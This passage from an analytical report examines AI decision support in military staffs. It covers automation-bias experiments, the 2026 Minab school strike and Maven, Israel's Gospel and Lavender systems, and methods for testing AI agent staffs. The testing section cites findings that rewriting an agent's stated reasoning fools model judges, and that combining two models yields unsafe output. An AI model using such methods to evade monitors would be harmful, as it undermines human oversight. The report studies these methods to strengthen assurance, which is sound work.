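Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill at the task.

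The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the source had been tested extensively as when told it was still being tested. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. This suggests that telling officers how well a system has been tested can affect how they use it. Kahn and colleagues think military education helps explain the cadets' performance but say they cannot prove it. The cadets answered three years after the civilians, and AI tools became far more familiar in that time.

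Both groups appeared to reject correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. Rejections of correct advice made up 44% of the cadets' AI-advised trials and 45% of the civilians'. These figures may greatly overstate their aversion to AI advice, because the cadets' total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct answer the cadet had already given. Keeping that answer would count as rejecting correct advice. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 AI-advised trials in all, close to the 516 the paper counts.

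In an Australian experiment, machine labels had no detectable effect on trainee officers' decisions to shoot, whether the labels were right or wrong. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes how 81 trainees operated a simulated remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops and might be carrying a rifle or a camera. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these were wrong. The trainees could see the object for themselves and seem to have relied on what they saw, which a commander reading a summary of forty intercepts cannot do.

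The largest recent study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel on a replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, and explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion.

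Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

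This is better evidence about soldiers than any War College anecdote, but it doesn't show whether they catch a machine's mistakes. A soldier might approve fewer strikes recommended by software and still approve the wrong ones. Participants in an experiment also know that researchers will examine their choices and that nobody will die.

Surveys of more senior officers suggest that their trust in AI depends on the system's features. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI systems with varying features. They trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when international bodies oversaw it. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. But the officers gave their opinions without having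 to act on a recommendation under a deadline.

Differences in the tasks and in the accuracy of the advice could explain why the experiments and the War College game seem to conflict. Recognising a rifle takes a glance, while checking a campaign plan against its supplies takes hours, so officers have more reason to accept the plan as given. The AI advice at West Point was also wrong about half the time, which could make attentive people wary. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that automation bias caused more errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has received 200 good march times in a row is therefore probably more likely to accept a bad one than any of these participants were.

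### Mission command

Mission command leaves subordinates free to decide how to carry out a commander's intent. For example, a brigade commander might tell a company to hold the north bridge over a river so that a hospital can move out by Thursday. If the enemy appears at an unmarked ford, the company commander can move a platoon there without asking, because the purpose of the order is clear. Mission command depends on trust, a shared understanding of the mission and subordinates who take the initiative.

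US Army doctrine distinguishes the art of command, which includes judgement and leadership, from the science of control, the procedures and systems that support it. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that AI can help with control, but argue that heavy reliance on it undermines the art of command. They say officers who work through a problem come to "own" it, and can explain and adapt the plan because they know why they chose it. If software supplies the plan, the staff may be unable to tell a company why a bridge matters, and the company then has less to guide it when something unexpected happens.

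*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that AI may deprive commanders of the practice they need to develop *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a whole situation at a glance. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz considered this ability essential to command. The paper also argues that if many headquarters use the same models, officers lose the variety of thinking that helps them notice what the models miss.

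How much these arguments apply depends on which tasks a staff gives to the machine. The brigade at Fort Polk worked out its courses of action by hand and used language models to write them up, so its planners still knew the reasons for the plan. Wilcox and Metcalf's warning applies much more to a staff that asks for a finished plan and then edits it.

Wilcox and Metcalf's further claim, that language models by design cannot reason about unprecedented situations, is much weaker. They argue that models generalise from past cases, while command requires abductive reasoning, which they describe as inference about problems with no precedent. Their evidence comes from an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which student Army strategists wrote American policy proposals for a scenario following a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the model, Donovan, mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf infer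 that the model could not introduce a consideration absent from the scenario and the students' papers.

But a connection between China and Taiwan is not unprecedented. Analysts had written about it for decades, and GPT-4o's training data would have contained a lot of that writing. The model failed to mention something relevant that nobody had asked about. The students also failed to mention it, yet Wilcox and Metcalf do not consider them incapable of abductive reasoning.

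GPT-4o was already more than a year old at the time, and language models have advanced greatly since. They have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so it is no longer plausible that their design limits them to repeating known solutions. A proof is easier to check than a campaign plan, however, and mathematics has no enemy trying to deceive the solver. In the Air Force's DASH 3 trial, planning software also outperformed human crews on problems chosen to be unfamiliar, though the software's developers had prepared the data.

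A narrower version of the claim is better supported. Models often miss what a planner would have to infer, as the *MA-Bench* results showed, so staffs should ask them directly about considerations that the documents do not raise. For example, the students could have asked what China might want besides the damage from the cyberattack.

In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) argue that AI can give subordinates more freedom. They think mission command works best when subordinates send detailed reports up and commanders send short statements of intent down. AI would organise the raw data and then select what each level needs, such as a terrain analysis for a platoon leader or refined options for a brigade. Because people decide worse when they have too much information, units that receive less but more relevant data could act sooner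 without waiting for orders.

Faster staff work at Fort Polk left subordinate units more time, which offers some support for this. A company has more freedom with an order that arrives six hours earlier than with a perfect order that arrives too late.

Matei and Reed propose a framework without testing it, and they acknowledge two dangers. A general who can see every platoon on a screen may start giving orders to platoons, and people who trust AI too much may let it command in practice. Selecting information for commanders creates a further difficulty, because initiative often begins when someone on the ground notices a detail that the plan did not anticipate. If software filters out an unmarked ford as irrelevant to the company's task, the company commander has no reason to act on it, despite being free to do so. Letting subordinates open the full data when they want to would preserve most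 of the benefit, as long as the network still works.

### Remedies and their evidence

Having people form their own view before they see a machine's recommendation has some of the best experimental support. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. One group recorded a judgement about a classroom problem before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading.

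When the advice was misleading, participants who had judged before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of giving a correct final answer with the right reason. On an item that half of the other group would get right, about 66% of those who judged first would do so. When the advice was good, the two groups did not differ significantly, but the estimate slightly favored not judging first. The uncertainty is wide enough to include a real drop in accuracy from judging first, from 50% correct to as low as 37%. The participants were also trainee teachers under no threat, and their conditions were very different from those in a command post at night.

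In the War College game, the organisers had already delayed that team's use of AI, and the machine's plan still anchored it, which suggests that delay alone may not be enough. Yan's participants had to record an answer, which gave them something to compare with the recommendation. A staff could adopt the same rule. Before opening the software's plan, the operations officer would write down a preferred course of action, the main reason for it and the fact most likely to change it, which would take only three lines.

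Showing the evidence behind a recommendation is more popular, but its effects are mixed. It reduced aversion in the Israeli experiments, but Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that favours designs that prompt people to check the output independently, and warns that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A link to the original drone frame is therefore more useful than a fluent paragraph explaining why the object is a tank.

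Showing officers alternative plans can reduce anchoring if the plans differ in substance. For the river, the screen could show the plan to send one company beside the plan to send the whole reserve, along with how much weight on risk would reverse their ranking. Showing three versions of the same attack would only make the first idea look better supported.

Planting wrong recommendations among the real ones keeps reviewers alert by making errors more common. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who almost never sees a wrong recommendation is likely to miss more of them for the same reason. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that people who had experienced failures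 of an automated aid during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, although this did not remove the problem entirely.

Wilcox and Metcalf similarly want planners to make models fail in training before using them in operations. Planted errors would also show how well reviewers catch mistakes. If a staff catches 14 of 20 in an exercise, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so a useful estimate requires several exercises. Planting errors is riskier in live operations because a false target that the reviewer misses could reach a gun crew. Software would have to withdraw the target at the moment of approval.

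Units also need a way to learn from unplanned errors. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that each unit have a responsible AI officer to document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. If a brigade logged every wrong march time, it would have its own estimate within a few months of how often the system's march times are wrong.

The argument for limiting how quickly officers can approve flags is mostly arithmetic. If four officers have two hours to review the detector's 680 flags, they can spend about 42 seconds on each. At five minutes per flag, they can review only 96. With a cap, the commander would have to find more reviewers, wait, or accept that most of the flags will go unused. Without one, the officers can clear the whole list by looking less carefully, and all 680 decisions will still be recorded as human ones.

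A cap should apply only to approvals, so that officers can still reject an obvious tractor in two seconds. Its drawbacks are that military vehicles may escape while they wait in the queue and that the software's ranking determines which flags officers see first. Officers could check the ranking by reviewing a few flags drawn at random from the bottom of the list.

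## Machine-assisted targeting in Iran and Gaza

Targeting is the staff work of choosing what to attack, when and with which weapon. Armed forces have used AI to advise on targeting in at least two recent wars, in Iran and in Gaza. Most of the records are secret, so much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and officers.

### From detection to assessment

Suppose the corps above the brigade at the river suspects that a warehouse on the far bank holds ammunition. American doctrine takes such a target through six phases, which Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists in a legal analysis. They run from the commander's objectives, through target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision and the mission itself, to assessment afterwards. In practice the work looks roughly like this:

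| Step | What software can do | What a person is supposed to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mark trucks outside the warehouse, or find the site in a database | Whether the site deserves an analyst's time |
| Identification | Gather images, intercepts and old reports; flag outdated records | Whether the site is a military target today |
| Collateral damage estimate | Draw the weapon's blast area on a map and add up the likely occupants | Whether to believe the estimate, and who may accept that risk |
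| Legal review | Check the site against no-strike lists | Whether an attack would be lawful |
| Choice of weapon | Rank aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel | Which weapon to use, and at what hour |
| Approval | Display the file and record the decision | Whether to strike |
| Assessment | Compare images from before and after | What the strike hit, whom it harmed, and whether to strike again |

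Every later step depends on the identification. If the database lists a warehouse as an ammunition store, the software may estimate that no civilians are inside, even if sixty families moved in last month. The military lawyer then weighs zero expected civilian deaths against the military gain, and the commander receives a file that has passed several checks, all of which relied on the same wrong record.

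Forces prepare most fixed targets, such as buildings, days or years ahead, and the main danger is that the site has changed since someone identified it. They have only minutes to deal with other targets, such as a missile launcher that has just left a tunnel, so the main danger there is a rushed identification.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. It also cites news reports that the military used the language model Claude through Maven during the war.

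The tenfold comparison is hard to check. Central Command had already given GAO the same ratio in 2025, so it may come from earlier experiments rather than from this war. Large opening attacks also predate Maven. On the first day of the main air campaign against Iraq in March 2003, the coalition flew about 1,700 sorties and launched about 500 cruise missiles. Maven probably helps by reducing the number of people and hours needed to prepare such an attack.

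A thousand targets in a day means one every 86 seconds. Twenty reviewers, the size of the targeting cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, would have 480 person-hours if they all worked the full 24 hours, or about 29 minutes of one reviewer's time per target. Separate checks of identity, civilian risk, law and choice of weapon would get about seven minutes each.

These figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target. Nobody has published the number of reviewers, and officers probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The drop in pace after the first day supports this. The US military said it had struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks, an average of about 385 a day after the first day. The first day may have used up a prepared list, though a shortage of missiles or of remaining targets could also explain the drop.

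It is also unclear what counts as one target. Satellite images showed damage to about twelve structures in a naval compound in the town of Minab. If the military counted each structure separately, one analyst's work on the compound could have covered a dozen targets.

Preparing targets early allows more time for review, but the records can go out of date, so someone has to check each target again shortly before the attack. If each check takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 person-hours, or a little over eight hours for 20 people. A force with recent images could have done this the day before the war.

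### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The research group Forensic Architecture and the broadcaster Sky News jointly investigated the attack and put the time at about 11:22. They counted nine strikes on the area within a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building hit. Saturday is a normal school day in Iran, and the school was open. Teachers had heard of attacks on Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children. Several parents died at the school.

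A UN fact-finding mission reported that the Minab school strike killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156 in April. Earlier counts were higher. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials.

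Accounts of the attack also differ on the number of missiles. The UN mission found that two hit the school, while Just Security, writing earlier, counted three. Medics and a parent told Middle East Eye that the principal had moved surviving pupils into a prayer room, and that a second missile then hit the room. Forensic Architecture argues that American forces could have reassessed the target after Iranian media reported the first hit and before later strikes on the area. They would have had no practical chance to do so if they had programmed all the missiles in advance and nobody was watching the results.

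The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school had three public entrances of its own, a sports field and walls painted pink and blue. It had been visible online for years.

The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Weapons experts identified it as a Tomahawk from fragments and video footage, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The American military has not formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

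### How an old label reached a strike list

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Central Command officers had set the coordinates using a Defense Intelligence Agency record that still described the school as part of the base. People briefed on the inquiry said it had not yet established why the officers used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported similar findings, citing an American official and a person familiar with the targeting.

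In July, CNN reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned users that the intelligence needed rechecking, and that officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Harici, relaying the same report, adds that targets needed a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list. Two of the sources said senior commanders' decision to ignore the warnings had contributed directly to the strike.

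None of these accounts gives the number of targets that carried such a warning. If only ten did, acting on the warnings would have taken about two hours, and ignoring them was a serious lapse. If 600 did, officers had probably come to treat the warning as a normal part of the screen, and the military had started a war with a target list that was mostly out of date.

Bloomberg published the most detailed account on 18 September, based on people involved in the internal review, who described a series of avoidable failures. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), some intelligence analysts had noticed that the site had changed, but nobody had entered this in the main targeting database. Trump had asked for an overwhelming opening attack only days before the war, which shortened the time for compiling targets. Specialists in preventing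 civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

According to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's report, Maven recommended the school's site, among others, for attack on the first day. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars reportedly took minutes, and some Central Command staff reportedly trusted the recommendations too much. Several outlets have repeated these claims, but they all rely on Bloomberg's sources, so they do not independently confirm them.

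### The evidence for a role for AI

"AI caused the strike" could mean several things, and the evidence for each is different:

| Possible role | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Software mistook the school for a military building in an image | None published | The wrong label came from an existing intelligence record |
| Software carried the old label into a list of recommended targets | Bloomberg's sources | The Pentagon has not published its findings; in March, officials called an AI cause unlikely |
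| Fast recommendations led officers to check less | Bloomberg's sources describe too much trust in Maven | Commanders also faced a short deadline and reportedly ignored warnings |
| Software ordered the strike | None published | The Pentagon and Bloomberg's sources all describe a human decision |

The second role is plausible because Maven is built to draw on existing records. Just Security argues that if Maven or a similar tool took in the old label without checking it, the software may have given an existing error "a false aura of analytical confidence". The United States also attributes the Belgrade embassy bombing, which involved no AI, to an outdated record.

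CNN's account is partly favourable to the software. If it is accurate, a computer correctly flagged the record as old, and people overrode the warning. The published accounts do not make clear whether the warning appeared in Maven or in a separate program. If it was separate, an officer could have seen a ranked recommendation without the warning that the record behind it was old.

The two accounts are compatible, since an officer in a hurry can trust a recommendation and dismiss a warning about the same target. In both, the commanders' deadline matters as much as the software, but the software made the deadline easier to set. A commander can demand a list of 1,000 targets within days only if the staff have a way to produce one.

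### The military's replies and the September hearing

The White House responded to the first reports by saying that the investigation was still going on. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a thorough inquiry. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a further CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence. Lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings the same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. In November, after the vote, the Pentagon still described the inquiry as ongoing.

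Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on every strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, also said he believed a person had made the final decision. The dispute is about what the person who approved the strike knew and had time to check, and no published investigation has claimed that the final decision was made without a person.

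Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World, which cites Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Targeting staff also use more public information and follow stricter rules when reviewing targets before a strike.

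These changes address the reported causes, but Maven still cannot correct the main intelligence database. An analyst who learns that a barracks has become a clinic has to get the record changed elsewhere, which is the step that reportedly failed at Minab. More flags will also achieve little if officers can dismiss them as easily as before. A stronger rule would block approval of any target whose record is older than a set limit until a named person has looked at a recent image.

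Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing appears to be the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a House body that examines human rights but cannot pass legislation. If CNN's sources are right, Minab supports the witnesses' argument, because the school reached the list even though the procedure required a senior officer's approval.

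A day later the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Neither conclusion depends on whether the old record reached the officers through AI.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used target-recommendation software in Gaza on a large scale after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The best-known systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which reportedly rates people.

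In November 2023 the Israeli military said on its website that its Gospel system extracts intelligence automatically and recommends targets to an analyst, with the aim of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. Complete agreement could mean that the software is excellent, or that analysts approve whatever it recommends. Telling these apart would require comparing the recommendations with judgements that analysts made before seeing them.

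Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. That is about 730 times the earlier rate, but the earlier years were mostly quiet and the later figure covers only a few days of war.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. The score drew on signs such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. At one point, the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another tool, called "Where's Daddy?",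 alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home.

Lowering the cutoff score for such a list adds names, and a larger share of the added names will be wrong. According to Abraham's sources, commanders who wanted more targets had the cutoff lowered. The officers also disagreed about who counted as a militant, for example whether a police officer employed by Hamas did, and a score cannot resolve that disagreement.

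The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time. If one name in ten was wrong across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked. With a sample of 300 names, that estimate could range from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. These figures don't measure deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

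One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that rate, a single officer could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake, because the armed groups have no women in such roles, but it would miss a man who shared a relative's phone or had the same name as a fighter.

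The sources also said that in the first weeks, officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. People set those limits, and even a perfectly accurate Lavender would have led to many civilian deaths under them, particularly if the strikes hit homes at night.

The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. According to the military, analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the legal definitions, and forces do not strike when they expect excessive harm to civilians. The two sides disagree more about how officers used the tool than about whether it existed, and written rules requiring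 an independent examination do not show that officers carried one out.

Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. In December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. The newspaper also found that the military often estimated the number of civilians in a building from the share of phones still active in the surrounding area.

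That method can give a badly wrong figure for a single building. If 20 people normally live in a building and a quarter of the area's phones remain, the estimate is five. But people who stay behind often gather in one place, and if three neighbouring families have moved in, there may be 30 people inside. The estimate would then be too low by a factor of six, even if the average for the area is exactly right.

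In September 2024, Human Rights Watch reviewed four of Israel's digital tools and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them could lead to violations of the laws of war. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up 17% of the deaths. The Israeli military disputed the figures. They also do not measure Lavender's error rate, because they cover every kind of attack, leave out fighters whom Israel could not name, and include civilians killed beside a correctly identified target.

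### What the two wars can show

Measuring the effect of AI advice would require comparing each war with the same war fought without it, and no such comparison exists. Critics can cite the school hit in Minab, and supporters can reply that tired analysts using paper maps might have hit more schools, but the public record is not enough to show which side is right.

Even if AI software clearly made strikes more accurate, it could increase the number of mistaken strikes by letting a staff hit more targets. Suppose a staff without AI strikes 100 targets and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes two mistaken strikes. If software halves the error rate to 1% but lets the staff strike 1,000 targets, there are ten. The additional strikes might also shorten the war and so save lives, but neither the Iranian nor the Gazan evidence can show whether they do.

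Whatever part Maven played, Minab is strong evidence against the claim that several stages of human review reliably catch an outdated record. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, it shows that a person can formally approve a target without examining the evidence. Neither case shows how often such failures happen. Israeli experiments found soldiers wary of software's recommendations, but the participants had no commander demanding more targets, so the results do not contradict the reports from Gaza.

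Investigators with access to the secret records could learn much more. For each strike, they would need the source of the recommendation, the age of the newest image, any warnings on the screen, how long each reviewer spent, and what the weapon hit. They could then compare strikes that began with a software recommendation with strikes from the same week that began with an analyst. Officers may give software the easier targets, so the comparison would have to account for the type of site and the time available. Maven and similar systems could log most of these details automatically, but someone has to establish afterwards what the weapon hit.

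## Testing AI staffs before and after they are fielded

The faults in the Minab targeting became public only after a missile hit a school. Armed forces test systems to find such faults earlier. But a commander needs to know how a system will behave in a war, and a test shows only how it behaved on certain days under certain conditions.

### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance case is meant to bridge that gap. It consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that the evidence supports them. Suppose the brigade at the river wants to rely on the claim that its AI staff reports every missing data feed within two minutes. These reports matter because an area can look empty on the map when its sensor has stopped sending data.

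For evidence, testers disconnect feeds 300 times during exercises, and the watch officer gets a warning every time. The argument also needs a reason to expect the same result at the river. One possible reason is that the brigade uses the same software and feeds, and that feeds fail in war the way they failed in the tests.

The last part of the claim is doubtful because the testers silenced the feeds by pulling out cables. A jammed drone link may instead keep repeating its last image, and software that checks only whether data is arriving will not warn the officer that the picture of an empty road is old. The 300 results are still correct, but they don't cover this case. The testers could add tests with repeated images or narrow the claim to feeds that go silent.

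In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose organising the approval of American military AI around such cases. Most of them work for the Pentagon's AI office, and Kapusta works for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The top claim in each case is that the system, used within its defined scope, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". Developers break this into smaller claims that they can test. A single case also brings together reviews that now run separately. For example, a security team may look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanics, and neither asks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

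### Eight assumptions about the system under test

Richard and colleagues say the argument is the weakest part of the case when the system is an AI agent. For their August 2026 study, they screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, extracted 240 testing practices, and asked what each method assumes about the system under test. They identified eight assumptions in four groups, and AI agents weaken all eight.

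Three assumptions concern specifiability, or whether testers can describe the system well enough in advance to choose sensible tests. The first is that testers, who cannot test everything, can sort cases into classes and try a few from each. In one of the study's examples, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit, and also moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who files both under "reassign a unit" may test only the harmless one. The second is that testers know the system's inputs. But an agent that maintains a naval picture chooses which ships and aircraft to query, so two runs of the same test may use different information. The third is that the system's connections stay fixed. When an ally's system joins a coalition network with its own rules of engagement, the approved list of connections is out of date.

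Another three assumptions concern stability. Testers assume that repeated runs sample the same process, but an agent's early steps shape its later ones, so two staffs can give it the same problem and get different plans without either making a mistake. Testers also assume that results stay valid until someone declares a change. On a ship, an agent may mix its own inferences with the observations it passes to the next watch. These inferences change its behaviour, but the software version stays the same and nothing prompts a retest. Finally, testers assume a fixed objective. If an agent gives the southern crossing a higher priority, its output doesn't show whether it has understood new intelligence or misunderstood the commander's intent.

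Composability is the assumption that parts that work separately will also work together. A supply agent, a strike agent and a reconnaissance agent may each produce a sound plan, but base them on different timetables. No test of a single agent can reveal this conflict. The sections of a human staff would probably find it while coordinating the plan.

Supervisability is the assumption that an officer understands the system and has the time and authority to stop a mistake. If an agent proposes new tasks for units whenever their status changes, officers have the least time to review each proposal when the fighting is heaviest. A rising approval rate may mean that the agent has improved or that officers have stopped reading the proposals. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to record how often officers reject proposals, and why.

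### Claims that testing can still support

Published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this AI staff is reliable", but Richard and colleagues list ten narrower claims that they could support as they mature:

| Claim | Main methods |
|---|---|
| The agent is fit for a stated role under stated conditions | List the conditions, as developers of self-driving cars do with roads and weather, and test across the list |
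| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks fine | Check each search and tool call as well as the answer |
| Software blocks certain serious actions | Write the rule in code and apply it before the action takes effect |
| Testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeat a task many times from the same starting memory and measure the spread |
| Testers can trace a change to its cause | Record and replay runs; alter parts of the memory |
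| Corrections reach everything that depends on them in time | Correct a fact, then check the summaries, copies and plans built on it |
| Tested agents still perform once combined | Rerun scenarios with different arrangements of agents; attack the whole group |
| Testers can observe what agents tell one another | Distort messages and measure the effect on the next agent |
| Testers can trace a group's failure to its source | Plant known errors where one agent hands work to another |
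| Testers can detect behaviour that appears only in the group | Track tool use and coordination over time |

The claim about blocked actions is among the easiest to support, because a rule such as "no order leaves without a named officer's approval" is precise enough for a program to check, unlike a rule that every plan must serve the commander's intent. The first claim is harder for an army to support than for a car maker, because an enemy, unlike the weather, looks for gaps in the list of test conditions.

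Checking every step requires a lot of reading, which testers may want to delegate to another language model. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the false-positive rate of language models acting as judges by up to 90%. They recommend using model judges to sort runs for human attention rather than to certify a system.

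Experimental evidence supports testing the whole group. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in 2024 that an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% using either model alone. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the figures do not predict how often an ordinary AI staff would fail.

The study's evidence is narrower than its conclusions might suggest. It covers public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and secret programmes or unwritten practice may fill some of the gaps. It included no experiments, and many of the methods it lists come from recent preprints and are untried in a headquarters. The ten claims also leave out supervisability, because measuring it takes experiments with people. The study is strong evidence about what published methods assume, but it cannot show how often those assumptions fail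 in use.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose testers give an AI staff 300 independent cases and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

and a higher failure rate would make it less likely still. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 1,000 recommendations a day, that still allows about ten failures daily.

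The true failure rate may be much lower, but 300 tests can't show that. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs without a failure, so lowering it to one failure a day takes about 3,000 such runs, and lowering it to one a month takes about 90,000. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

These figures depend on the runs being independent. If the testers wrote ten scenarios and ran each one 30 times, and the software handles each scenario the same way every time, they have in effect run only ten tests. Ten tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%. The mix of cases also matters, because an enemy may jam the brigade all day. If 15 of the 300 runs involved jamming and none failed, they show only that the failure rate during jamming is below 18%.

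Even a sound bound applies only to the system as tested. Suppose all 300 runs began with an empty memory. After three weeks at the river, the agent has hundreds of notes, some of them wrong, that affect its searches and answers. A new database gives it information it never handled in the tests. If the supplier replaces the language model, the same instructions may produce different plans. After any of these changes, the old results apply only to the extent that someone can argue the change makes no difference, and the confidence calculation does not include that argument.

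A retest of 30 runs restores only part of the assurance, because even if all are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Repeating all 300 runs takes little work if software can mark the answers, as it can for missing feeds. If an officer needs ten minutes to judge each answer, as with a course of action, the full retest takes 50 person-hours every time the supplier changes the model.

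### A test programme for the brigade

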